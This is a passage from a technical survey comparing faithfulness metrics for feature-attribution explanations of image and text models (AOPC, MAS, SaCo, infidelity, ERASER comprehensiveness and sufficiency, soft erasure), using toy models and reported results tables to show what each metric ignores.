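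Most of the correlations Gomez and colleagues measured were low. Across eleven combinations of model and explanation method, the deletion correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.57 and the insertion correlation from −0.12 to 0.04. Good calibration also did not coincide with good ordering. Of the six kinds of map they computed for a ResNet50 network, RISE had the highest deletion correlation (0.57) but only the fourth-best deletion score. Gomez and colleagues conclude only that nobody had designed the methods for calibration, not that the methods are bad.

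Like the order-based metrics, all these correlations have the weakness that adding a constant to every score does not change them. Adding 1 to every score of attribution A gives (1.5, 1.3, 1.2), and the correlation with the true contributions is still 1.00. But the ratio of the first score to the second is now 1.15, while the true ratio is 1.67. Gomez and colleagues define a perfectly calibrated map as one in which the ratio of any two scores equals the ratio of the corresponding effects, so a perfect correlation does not establish calibration by their definition.

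The same is true of sparsity, their third metric. It divides the largest score in a map by the mean score, after rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1:

sparsity = 1 / mean( (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min) ).

Subtracting the minimum removes any added constant. Sparsity does distinguish the four versions of the bird map. It measures how concentrated a map is, but because the formula doesn't involve the model, it cannot show whether the model's evidence is equally concentrated.

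Adding a constant a to every score leaves the correlations unchanged only because all groups have the same size. With n features in each group, every sum rises by n·a, and an equal shift in all sums doesn't affect a correlation. If the tester mixes groups of different sizes, the sums rise by different amounts and the correlation can change. In the toy model, using all groups of one and two features together leaves the correlation for A at 1.00 but lowers the one for A plus 1 to 0.90.

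It is less clear that a constant would mislead anyone. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) mention in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* that researchers often rescale heatmaps to between 0 and 1 before using them. This removes the constant, so the altered map looks the same as the original. Rescaling also changes the ratios that Walker's team wants to protect. Attribution A becomes (1, 0.33, 0), which suggests that feature 3 contributes nothing.

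### Metrics that notice an added constant

The strictest metric here is infidelity, which *Navigating Disagreement* attributes to Yeh and colleagues. Its source, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), treats an attribution as a set of predictions about how the output will respond to a change I in the input:

infidelity = E_I [ ( Σ eⱼ Iⱼ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ].

The first term is the predicted drop and the second is the actual drop. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between them over a chosen distribution of changes, so lower is better.

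The formula multiplies each score by the size of the change, so the score has to be an effect per unit of input, not a total contribution. The two can rank features in opposite orders even in a linear model. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the model predicts capital as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The second has the higher return per dollar, but if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000. Anyone who wants to test the size of a score first has to decide whether it measures effect per unit or total contribution.

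In the toy model every input is 1 and every baseline is 0, so the two kinds of score are the same. When each change removes one feature, infidelity is 0 for A, 0.014 for C, 0.027 for D and about 3,301 for B. Infidelity also depends on the unit of the scores. Doubling every score of A raises its infidelity to 0.127, which is worse than D's, even though A's scores are still in the correct proportions and D's are in the wrong order. Attribution methods do not all use the same unit, so raw infidelity can penalise a method for its choice of unit.

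Walker and colleagues wanted a metric that ignores the unit but still reacts to an added constant. The insertion version of their Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) works as follows:

1. Run the insertion test and rescale its probability curve to run from 0 to 1. The result is the model response, MR.
2. At each step, calculate what share of the map's total magnitude belongs to the pixels restored so far. This is the density response: DRₖ = (|e₍₁₎| + … + |e₍ₖ₎|) / (|e₍₁₎| + … + |e₍N₎|).
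3. Take the gap between the curves as the alignment penalty: APₖ = |MRₖ − DRₖ|.
4. Subtract the area under the penalty curve from the area under the model response. Higher is better.

For deletion, the density curve is 1 − DR, and the tester adds the penalty to the area under the model response. In an additive model whose features all contribute positively, scores exactly proportional to those contributions make the two curves coincide, so the penalty is zero.

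Their main example is a picture of a warplane with two maps. One comes from left integrated gradients (LIG), a variant of integrated gradients, and the other from guided backpropagation, which sends a signal backwards through the network and suppresses negative gradients. The LIG map looks noisy and the guided backpropagation map looks clean.

| Map | Area under model response | Alignment penalty | MAS |
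|---|---|---|---|
| Left integrated gradients | 0.992 | 0.183 | 0.809 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.975 | 0.067 | 0.908 |

LIG scores better than guided backpropagation on the ordinary insertion metric but worse on the MAS. Walker and colleagues consider the MAS result correct because the guided backpropagation map has less noise.

However, the model has very little influence on this result. Wherever the density curve lies below the model curve, subtracting the gap gives MR − (MR − DR) = DR, and the model response cancels out. Over the whole range,

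MAS = area under DR − 2 × (area by which DR exceeds MR).

For LIG, the model curve already covers 0.992 of the available area, so the density curve can exceed it by at most 0.008. The area under LIG's density curve must therefore be between 0.809 and 0.825. By the same argument, the area for guided backpropagation must be between 0.908 and 0.958. Guided backpropagation would have won on this area alone, which measures only how concentrated a map is. LIG's top pixels raised the probability slightly faster, so the insertion curve gives no reason to prefer the pixels that guided backpropagation chose, although one could argue that a concentrated map suits a model that recognises the plane from so few pixels.

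Guided backpropagation is also an awkward method for a faithfulness metric to rank first. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of networks with random ones, layer by layer, and found that guided backpropagation maps changed little when the upper layers were randomized. A map that hardly depends on those layers can't explain much of what they do. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) argues that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and the model's predictions for them differ, that feature should get a nonzero score. Guided backpropagation can give it zero if the model's output is flat at the input. Part of the clean background in a guided backpropagation map may therefore be features that affected the prediction.

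The warplane is one of many such cases. In tests of a ResNet101 network on ImageNet, guided backpropagation consistently had a better MAS than LIG, and LIG consistently had a better MAS than the plain gradient.

Walker and colleagues ran two further tests in support of the metric. In the first, they took maps for 1,000 images from each of two datasets and added constants equal to 5% to 50% of the largest score. MAS changed by about 20% to 28%, and the order-based metrics did not change. This confirms that MAS depends on the constant, which its formula already guarantees. In the second, they checked whether each metric ranks three explanation methods in the same order from image to image, and MAS was more consistent than the older metrics in 11 of 12 comparisons. But they had picked methods whose maps look very different, so a metric that measured only how concentrated a map is might well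 be consistent too.

### Weighing mistakes by size

Wu and colleagues agree that metrics should use the sizes of the scores, and also object to cumulative removal. By the time the tester removes the lowest-ranked tenth of an image, the other nine-tenths are gone, so the last drop in confidence is weak evidence of how much those pixels matter. In one of their examples, the model's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 once the top 30% of pixels were gone, and it stayed that low as the rest were removed. This happened for a good map, a mediocre one and random scores, and all three had a high AOPC.

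Their metric, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), removes each group of pixels separately:

1. Sort the pixels by score and divide them into K groups of equal size, usually ten. Let sᵢ be the sum of the scores in group i.
2. Replace one group at a time with the image's mean value, leaving the rest intact, and record the drop in the probability of the predicted class.
3. For every pair of groups, check whether the group with the higher scores also causes at least as large a drop. If it does, add the difference sᵢ − sⱼ to the total. Otherwise subtract it.
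4. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences, so that the result lies between −1 and 1.

Random attribution scores should get an average SaCo of zero, and Wu and colleagues found values near zero on all three of their datasets. SaCo therefore has a fixed reference point, like the ABPC. SaCo, like the correlations, stays the same when a constant is added to every score, because the constant cancels out of the differences between groups.

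With one feature per group, the sizes of the scores affect SaCo only when the order is wrong, because SaCo looks only at which of two drops is larger. Any attribution with the correct order gets a perfect 1.00, as A, B and C of the toy model do. D gets 0.33, but it would get 0.99 if its two swapped scores were 0.399 and 0.401 instead of 0.3 and 0.5. This is an improvement over AOPC, which penalises both versions of the mistake equally, because a near-tie in the scores is only a weak claim about the order.

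The number of groups affects how methods rank. Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on ImageNet with 5, 10 and 20 groups, averaging over three vision transformers (image models built on the attention mechanism). One method, ATTCAT, ranked sixth with 5 groups and second with 20, only 0.003 behind the top method.

Li and colleagues look at a different aspect of size: whether a map gives weight to features that the model does not use. They define two quantities. Soundness is the share of the map's total score that falls on features with predictive information. Completeness is the share of all the predictive information that lies in features with a score above zero. (Some papers call the bookkeeping check "completeness" too, but it is a different test.)

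Nobody knows which features carry predictive information, so the tester has to measure soundness and completeness indirectly. To estimate soundness, the tester adds features in batches, highest scores first, until the model reaches a chosen accuracy across the dataset. A batch that raises the accuracy by less than a small threshold counts as uninformative. Soundness is the informative batches' share of the total score of the features added so far. To compare maps for completeness, the tester removes every feature whose score exceeds a chosen value and measures how far the accuracy falls. A larger fall means a more complete map.

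The workaround assumes that if a model is more accurate on one set of features than on another, the first set contains more predictive information. The procedure can also misjudge features that help only in combination, because it may class a batch as uninformative before adding the features that complement it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the estimate, which is partly why they add features in batches.

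They compared their metrics with deletion and with ROAD, another removal test, by altering maps for a VGG16 network. The alterations changed the scores a lot and the order very little. They then measured how far apart the resulting curves were:

| Metric | Smallest distance between the curves |
|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.503 |
| Soundness | 0.183 |
| Deletion | 0.019 |
| ROAD | 0.014 |

An order-based metric could hardly have responded differently here, because Li and colleagues chose alterations that barely changed the order. Their experiment with a transparent linear model of 200 features is a better test, because they knew the correct map. Adding false scores lowered soundness, and deleting true ones lowered completeness, as intended.

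Neither metric tests proportionality. All three features of the toy model are predictive, so A, B, C and D all have a soundness of 1. To measure completeness, suppose we divide each attribution by its largest score, remove every feature above 0.5, and use the toy model's output in place of accuracy. The output falls by 0.8 for A and D, by 0.5 for B and by 1.0 for C. The nearly uniform attribution C gets a better result than the correct one because completeness does not penalize scores that are too high. Soundness penalizes them only when some features are irrelevant.

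The two metrics are more useful for diagnosing what kind of error a method makes. For example, averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies of an image improved soundness much more than completeness. Li and colleagues suggest choosing a method by how serious each error would be. A doctor who must not overlook a relevant feature needs completeness, while soundness matters more where false leads do harm.

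### What each metric ignores

The table orders these metrics by which changes to the scores leave the result the same. Each row allows fewer such changes than the row above it.

| Changes that have no effect | Metrics | What the metric takes the scores to claim |
|---|---|---|
| Any change that keeps the same k features on top | Removing or keeping only the top k features | These k features matter most |
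| Any change that keeps the order | AOPC, deletion, insertion | This feature matters more than that one |
| Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive number | Correlation metrics with a fixed group size, SaCo | The gaps between scores are meaningful |
| Multiplying by a positive number | MAS, soundness | The ratios between scores are meaningful |
| None | Infidelity | The scores predict changes in output |

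The last column follows an argument in *Navigating Disagreement*, which points out that an attribution does not come with a fixed claim. One can read it as predicting changes in output, as ranking the features or as selecting a few of them. On this view, metrics disagree because they test different claims, and none of them is the correct measure of faithfulness for every purpose. (Soft erasure, which removes part of each word depending on its score, is another way to make a removal test depend on the sizes.)

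The toy model shows how much the choice matters. Here, MAS is the insertion version, averaged over the three steps, and infidelity is again computed by removing single features.

| Attribution | AOPC | Correlation | SaCo | MAS | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.767 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.767 | 0 |
| A plus 1 (1.5, 1.3, 1.2) | 0.767 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.692 | 1.00 |
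| B (100, 2, 1) | 0.767 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.546 | 3,301 |
| C (0.34, 0.33, 0.32) | 0.767 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.673 | 0.014 |
| D (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.700 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.633 | 0.027 |

D scores worst on AOPC, correlation and SaCo, while B scores worst on MAS and infidelity. Taking the sizes into account therefore doesn't settle whether exaggerating one feature is worse than swapping two. B would be better for a user who acts on the top feature, and D for a user who wants to know whether the other features can be ignored.

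### Whether there is a right size to match

In an additive model, each feature's correct contribution is unambiguous, so it makes sense to test whether the scores are proportional to these contributions. When features interact, each feature has several effects, and the metrics above use different ones.

The three-feature example from Hama and colleagues, in which features 1 and 2 overlap, makes this concrete. Removing a pair lowers the output by 3.5 (features 1 and 2), 4 (features 1 and 3) or 3 (features 2 and 3), and removing all three lowers it by 4.5. Here are the scores that different tests would consider exactly right:

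| Test | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-n with single features | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sensitivity-n with pairs | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Shapley values | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Drops when deleting in the order 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |

The rows differ in the ratios and even in the order of features 2 and 3, because one number per feature is not enough to describe how features interact. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the gradient-based and occlusion methods they study, which satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

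This may also explain part of the low correlations that Gomez and colleagues found. In the three-feature example, the exact Shapley values have a deletion correlation of 0.93 but an insertion correlation of only 0.19, because inserting the features in the order 1, 2, 3 raises the output by 1.5, then 2, then 1, so the largest rise comes second. A low insertion correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the scores are poor.

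A related problem with MAS is that it gives every attribution in this example an insertion penalty, including ones that a reasonable person might call correct. The tester adds pixels in descending order of score, so the density curve rises in ever smaller steps. The model response can match it only if it also rises in ever smaller steps, and none of the six possible insertion orders makes it do this.

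Ancona and colleagues observed the same kind of conflict in a real network that classifies handwritten digits. They removed pixels from an image of a zero, following two attributions. The attribution that measures each pixel's effect separately identified the pixels with the largest immediate impact, but after about 20 removals, integrated gradients produced the larger change. They conclude that the first method better describes features in isolation and the second better describes their joint effect.

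An attribution can match the sizes of the output changes perfectly and still make a poor choice of top features. *Navigating Disagreement* constructs a model with four features and an output of 20, in which removing each feature alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An attribution with exactly those scores has an infidelity of 0 for single removals. Removing its top two, features 1 and 2, lowers the output by 14, and keeping only those two lowers it by 19. The attribution (2, 1, 4, 3) has an infidelity of 28 but does better on both tests. Removing its top two, features 3 and 4, lowers the output by 19, and keeping only those two lowers it by 14. Either of these features can largely replace the other, so removing one at a time understates their importance.

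The same paper describes a setting where the treatment of interactions has practical consequences. Lenders in the United States who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, but they need not say how much each reason counted. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, and neither raises it alone. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a lender using them to choose two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

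Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so both would get a score of zero. The applicant sees only the top two reasons, not these numbers, but the lender still has to decide how to divide a joint effect before it can choose those two.

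## Removing words: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and soft erasure

The applicant in the lending example sees a short list of reasons and no numbers. Explanations of text classifiers often take the same form: a few highlighted words, called a rationale. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They also proposed two scores for whether a model had relied on a given rationale. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for a text x, and r is the rationale, then

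comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

Removing a good rationale should make the model much less confident, so high comprehensiveness is better. Keeping only the rationale should barely change the model's confidence, so low sufficiency is better. Comprehensiveness corresponds to one point on the deletion curve from the image tests, and sufficiency to one point on the insertion curve.

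DeYoung and colleagues delete the words from the text. A mask token would keep a word's place, but deletion shortens the text and puts words that were apart next to each other. It can also leave a fluent phrase with the opposite meaning, as when "not good" becomes "good".

### What a score at one cut-off can see

If an attribution scores every word, the tester takes the k highest-scoring words as the rationale. ERASER sets k to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. The result then depends only on which words are in the top k, so the sizes of the scores and the order of words inside or outside that set have no further effect.

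Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.90 to the positive class for the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is truly wonderful". The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Words in the rationale | Probability without them | Probability with only them |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| truly | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| truly, wonderful | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| plot, but, acting, truly, wonderful | 0.10 | 0.92 |

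Attribution P ranks "wonderful" first, then "truly", "acting", "but" and "plot". Attribution Q swaps the first two words. With k = 2, both have a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency of −0.03. Sufficiency is negative because the model is more confident without the remark about the plot. But with k = 1, P has a comprehensiveness of 0.50 and Q only 0.05.

Ten words have 3,628,800 possible orders but only 45 possible top pairs, so a score at k = 2 can take at most 45 values. Averaging over several cut-offs recovers more of the order. Over the top 1, 2 and 5 words, P has an average comprehensiveness of 0.63 and Q of 0.48. The average stays the same if "acting" and "plot" swap places, because both words enter the rationale at the third cut-off. These three cut-offs can distinguish at most 5,040 groups of orders, with 720 orders in each.

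ERASER's second version averages in this way over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words:

aggregate comprehensiveness = (1/6) Σₖ [ m(x) − m(x without the words up to bin k) ], with k running from 0 to 5.

The term for k = 0 is zero because no words are removed. DeYoung and colleagues call the result an AOPC, but it weights the ranks differently from the full curve. In an additive model, a word in the top 1% counts in five terms, a word between 1% and 5% in four, and a word in the bottom half in none. Mistakes near the top of the ranking therefore affect the score more than mistakes further down.

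The percentages work less well for short texts. The sentence pairs in e-SNLI, one of the seven datasets, average 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the top 1% and the top 5% are both less than one token. The formula has no rounding rule. For the sentence above, rounding up counts the top word three times and gives P and Q scores of 0.48 and 0.26. Rounding down gives 0.32 and 0.24, which reduces the gap between them from 0.22 to 0.08.

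DeYoung and colleagues compared three attributions with random scores. These are the results for a BERT-based classifier on movie reviews, on FEVER (checking claims against a source text) and on e-SNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another):

| Attribution | Reviews, comp. | Reviews, suff. | FEVER, comp. | FEVER, suff. | e-SNLI, comp. | e-SNLI, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
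| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME did best throughout. Attention, which scores words by the weights the model uses to combine them, was barely distinguishable from random scores on FEVER. On e-SNLI it beat random scores on comprehensiveness but did worse than them on sufficiency. Despite these weak results on faithfulness, attention was often the most plausible method, meaning that its scores agreed best with the passages people had marked.

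### Masking each word in proportion to its score

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, object that these metrics treat all the words in a rationale alike. Their alternative, soft erasure, damages every word to a degree that depends on its score. A language model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and the test works on those numbers:

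1. For a word with importance score a, between 0 and 1, keep each number in its vector with probability a and set the others to zero. Record the drop in the predicted class's probability, d_keep, counting any rise as zero.
2. Do the same with probability 1 − a, so that important words suffer most. Call this drop d_remove.
3. Set every vector to zero and record the drop d₀.

The two scores then simplify to

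Soft-NS = 1 − d_keep / d₀ (normalised soft sufficiency),

Soft-NC = d_remove / d₀ (normalised soft comprehensiveness).

Higher is better for both, so sufficiency has changed direction.

Zhao and Aletras compared the soft metrics with the old ones using diagnosticity, a measure from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022). Diagnosticity is the share of cases in which a metric scores a real attribution as more faithful than a random one for the same text. They tested five attribution methods, including attention and integrated gradients, on BERT and two related models. The datasets were SST (sentiment of single sentences), AG (news topics), Evidence Inference (results of medical trials) and MultiRC (reading comprehension).

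| Dataset | Comprehensiveness | Soft-NC | Sufficiency | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.384 | 0.467 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.344 | 0.560 |
| AG | 0.416 | 0.649 | 0.385 | 0.294 |
| MultiRC | 0.434 | 0.406 | 0.282 | 0.527 |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.529 | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better in six of the eight comparisons, but three of the four averages are below 0.5, the expected score for random choices.

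The older metrics did far better in *A Comparative Study*, where comprehensiveness scored the real attribution as more faithful in 75% of cases on SST and 74% on AG, also with BERT. The attribution methods may explain part of the discrepancy, since that study included LIME and another method that measure output changes directly. Ties may also contribute, because Zhao and Aletras count a rise in probability as zero, so two attributions can tie, and diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure. Random masking would break such ties and move a score towards 0.5 without making the metric better at distinguishing attributions, but this would not explain the values above 0.6.

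### Whether larger or flatter scores gain

Soft erasure uses each attribution score as a probability, so an attribution with higher scores keeps more text in the sufficiency test and erases more in the comprehensiveness test. Both effects raise its measured faithfulness.

An additive model shows how far this can go. If feature j contributes cⱼ ≥ 0 and has score aⱼ, the expected drop is Σ aⱼcⱼ after soft removal and Σ (1 − aⱼ)cⱼ after soft keeping, while d₀ = Σ cⱼ. On average, therefore,

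Soft-NC = Soft-NS = Σ aⱼcⱼ / Σ cⱼ.

The two metrics give the same result, and an attribution that gives every feature a score of 1 gets a perfect result on both. Doubling all scores doubles the result, as long as none exceeds 1.

Whether flatness helps depends on how the tester first brings the scores into the range from 0 to 1. Here are the four attributions from the first section, for the model 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃:

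| Attribution | Soft score if the largest score becomes 1 | Soft score if the scores sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), correct | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| B (100, 2, 1), exaggerated | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| C (0.34, 0.33, 0.32), nearly flat | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| D (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), top two swapped | 0.68 | 0.34 |

The correct attribution ranks first under neither normalisation. Dividing by the largest score favours the flat attribution, and dividing by the sum favours the exaggerated one.

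One of Zhao and Aletras's examples, a sports report, may show the same effect. Integrated gradients gave its words very similar scores. The attribution's comprehensiveness was close to that of a random one (0.186 against 0.194), but its Soft-NC was 0.997 and its Soft-NS 0.962. Zhao and Aletras count this as a success for the soft metrics. If every word had a score of 0.5, however, soft keeping and soft removal would be the same operation, and the two results would add up to 1 on average. A sum of 1.96 from a nearly flat attribution suggests that its scores were high, but this is a guess because Zhao and Aletras do not report them.

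### When the model writes text

A classifier makes one prediction per text, but a decoder-only language model, the kind behind chatbots, generates one token at a time, and each new token needs its own attribution over everything before it. Each token also comes from a vocabulary of many thousands. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) found that the probability of a single token was too sensitive for the soft metrics, because it fell almost to zero after almost any damage to the input.

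They therefore compare the whole distribution over the vocabulary before and after the damage, using the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = (1/√2) √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ).

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. Replacing the drops in the soft formulas with this distance gives versions of the formulas for text generation.

This also changes what the metric measures. Suppose a model gives "Nashville" a probability of 0.6, "Memphis" 0.3 and "Knoxville" 0.1, and removing some words from the input swaps the last two probabilities. The Hellinger distance is 0.23, although the probability of "Nashville", the word being explained, has not changed. The distance also has no sign, so damage that makes the model more confident counts the same as damage that makes it less confident.

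### Holding the amount of text fixed

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) measured how much text the soft metrics keep under different attributions. On IMDb film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the metrics kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 8 with Value Zeroing, which blanks out one word's representation at a time. Random scores had the second-highest Soft-NS of eight methods (0.132) and Value Zeroing had the lowest (0.032). The rank correlation between words kept and Soft-NS across the eight methods works out at about 0.83. Soft-NC showed this bias toward keeping more words much less clearly, since random scores got 0.005, no better than most of the other methods.

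Their remedy is to make every attribution keep the same expected share of words, π:

1. Start from scores sⱼ between 0 and 1.
2. Find the exponent α for which the average of sⱼ^α equals π.
3. Use sⱼ^α in place of sⱼ in the soft metrics, averaging over 15 random draws.
4. Repeat for π = 0.05, 0.10, …, 0.95, and take the area under the resulting curve.

"Controlled retained information" thus means that the expected number of words kept is fixed. For π-Soft-NC, the comprehensiveness version, π is the expected share of words removed. As Huang and Chan write the formula, a single random draw determines whether a whole word is kept, whereas Zhao and Aletras drew separately for each number in the word's vector.

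The exponent preserves the order of the scores. Raising all scores to the same power beforehand makes no difference, because α adjusts to compensate, but multiplying them by a constant does. An attribution can therefore still gain from its scale, though it can no longer gain by keeping more text. With π = 1/3 in the additive model above, attribution A keeps its scores of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and gets 0.38. If A is first multiplied by 1.8, the adjusted scores are about (0.75, 0.19, 0.06) and get 0.44. The best possible result, 0.50, comes from always keeping feature 1 and never the others. Huang and Chan expect the metric to favour "well-calibrated probabilities of importance", but in an additive model it favours all-or-nothing selection.

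Huang and Chan compared eight attribution methods and random scores on the Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Three datasets required a choice between two answers: IMDb, SST2 (sentiment of single sentences) and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage). On these, the metric scores the model's one-word answer. On the other two, the models answered why-questions about short stories (TellMeWhy) or continued biographies (WikiBio). For these longer outputs, Huang and Chan scored every fifth generated token and averaged the results.

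One of the eight methods, Grad-ELLM, is their own. It combines the similarity measure behind the model's attention with gradients. These are the average areas, where higher is better:

| Method | Llama, π-Soft-NS | Llama, π-Soft-NC | Mistral, π-Soft-NS | Mistral, π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Input × gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
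| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

Grad-ELLM has the best π-Soft-NC on both models, but its lead on Llama depends on BoolQ and its lead on Mistral is only 0.003. On Llama, its area for BoolQ is 2.398. Without BoolQ, its average is 0.550, behind Value Zeroing (0.568), attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552). An area above 1 means that removing some of the words changed the output more than blanking the whole text did, so a small denominator probably inflates these values. Huang and Chan also chose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model based on what performed best on these same metrics.

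Random scores are a surprisingly strong baseline. On SST2 with Mistral, they had the highest π-Soft-NC (0.466). Most methods beat them only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the attributions rank the wrong words highest.

ReAGent, which Zhao and Shan introduced together with the Hellinger version of the metrics, replaces random sets of words and measures how the next token's probability changes. In their paper it won 17 of 18 average comparisons under the uncontrolled metrics, but in Huang and Chan's tests it is close to random on π-Soft-NC. The control on text length may not be the main reason for the fall, because Huang and Chan also limited ReAGent to 32 steps per run to save computing time. In Zhao and Shan's tests it took between 108 and 364 steps on average, depending on the model.

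In a further test, Huang and Chan froze the model's attention weights at their values for the original text, so removing words could not redirect its attention. On Llama, Value Zeroing then had the best π-Soft-NC (0.532), and Grad-ELLM fell to 0.500.

### Counting changed answers

The π-metrics measure changes in probabilities. For the three datasets with fixed answers, Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests, removing or adding 5% of the tokens at a time and counting how often the model's answer flipped. A better attribution causes more flips in deletion and fewer in insertion, so a lower insertion area is better here, whereas for images a higher one is better.

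They count flips because they consider them more robust, and because they argue that a test measuring probabilities would give Value Zeroing an unfair advantage. Value Zeroing scores each word by the effect of blanking it, so in theory it should be the upper bound for such a test. That holds for additive models but can fail when features overlap, as in the example from Hama and colleagues.

Counting flips also discards information. If the model's answer to a text flips at some step and stays flipped, that text's curve shows only when the flip happened. *A Comparative Study* measured how often different metrics rated real attributions better than random ones for a BERT classifier. The rate was 67.6% for the share of words that must be removed to flip the answer, and 76.7% for comprehensiveness. It was only 8.1% for a test that removed just the top word, because one word rarely changes the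 answer and most pairs tied. If the model gives an empty text the same answer as the full text, the answer may never flip, however good the ranking.

On Llama, Value Zeroing still had the best deletion area, 0.286, against 0.269 for Grad-ELLM and 0.231 for random scores. In insertion, DeepLIFT did best with 0.142, and Grad-ELLM, with 0.175, did worse than every method except ReAGent and random scores. Huang and Chan attribute this to Grad-ELLM's dense scores, which are so close together that a little noise can change how the words are ranked.

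## What a score means: normalising by the best and worst order

Huang and Chan also report the deletion area for random scores on the same model, which makes their other deletion areas easier to interpret. Edin and colleagues propose two other reference points: the best and worst AOPC that any order of the features could get on the same model and input.

They calculate comprehensiveness as the full-length AOPC with the highest-ranked features removed first, and sufficiency as the AOPC of the reversed order. The highest possible AOPC is therefore the best possible comprehensiveness score, and the lowest is the best possible sufficiency score.

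### Four small models

Edin and colleagues show with four toy models that these limits differ from model to model. Each takes four features and outputs 1 for the input (1, 1, 1, 1), and removing a feature sets it to 0. Two of the models are linear:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

For this input, the correct importance scores are simply the weights.

| Model and direction | Order of removal | Drop after 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | AOPC |
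|---|---|---|---|
| f₁, most relevant first | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| f₁, least relevant first | 3, 1, 2, 4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| f₂, most relevant first | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |
| f₂, least relevant first | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 |

Both attributions are perfect, but f₂ gets the better score in both directions because it relies mostly on one feature. Even an attribution for f₂ that wrongly swaps the top two features beats the perfect one for f₁, with drops of 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 and an AOPC of 0.775. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be good in a model, but they would measure it separately, by the entropy of the scores (how evenly they are spread).

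The other two models contain interactions:

f₃ = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

An "or" term equals 1 if at least one of its features is present, and an "and" term only if both are. The best and worst orders can't be read off from weights here, so Edin and colleagues tried all 24 orders. The table gives one order that reaches each limit.

| Model and limit | Order of removal | Drop after 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | AOPC |
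|---|---|---|---|
| f₃, highest | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.600 |
| f₃, lowest | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.325 |
| f₄, highest | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 |
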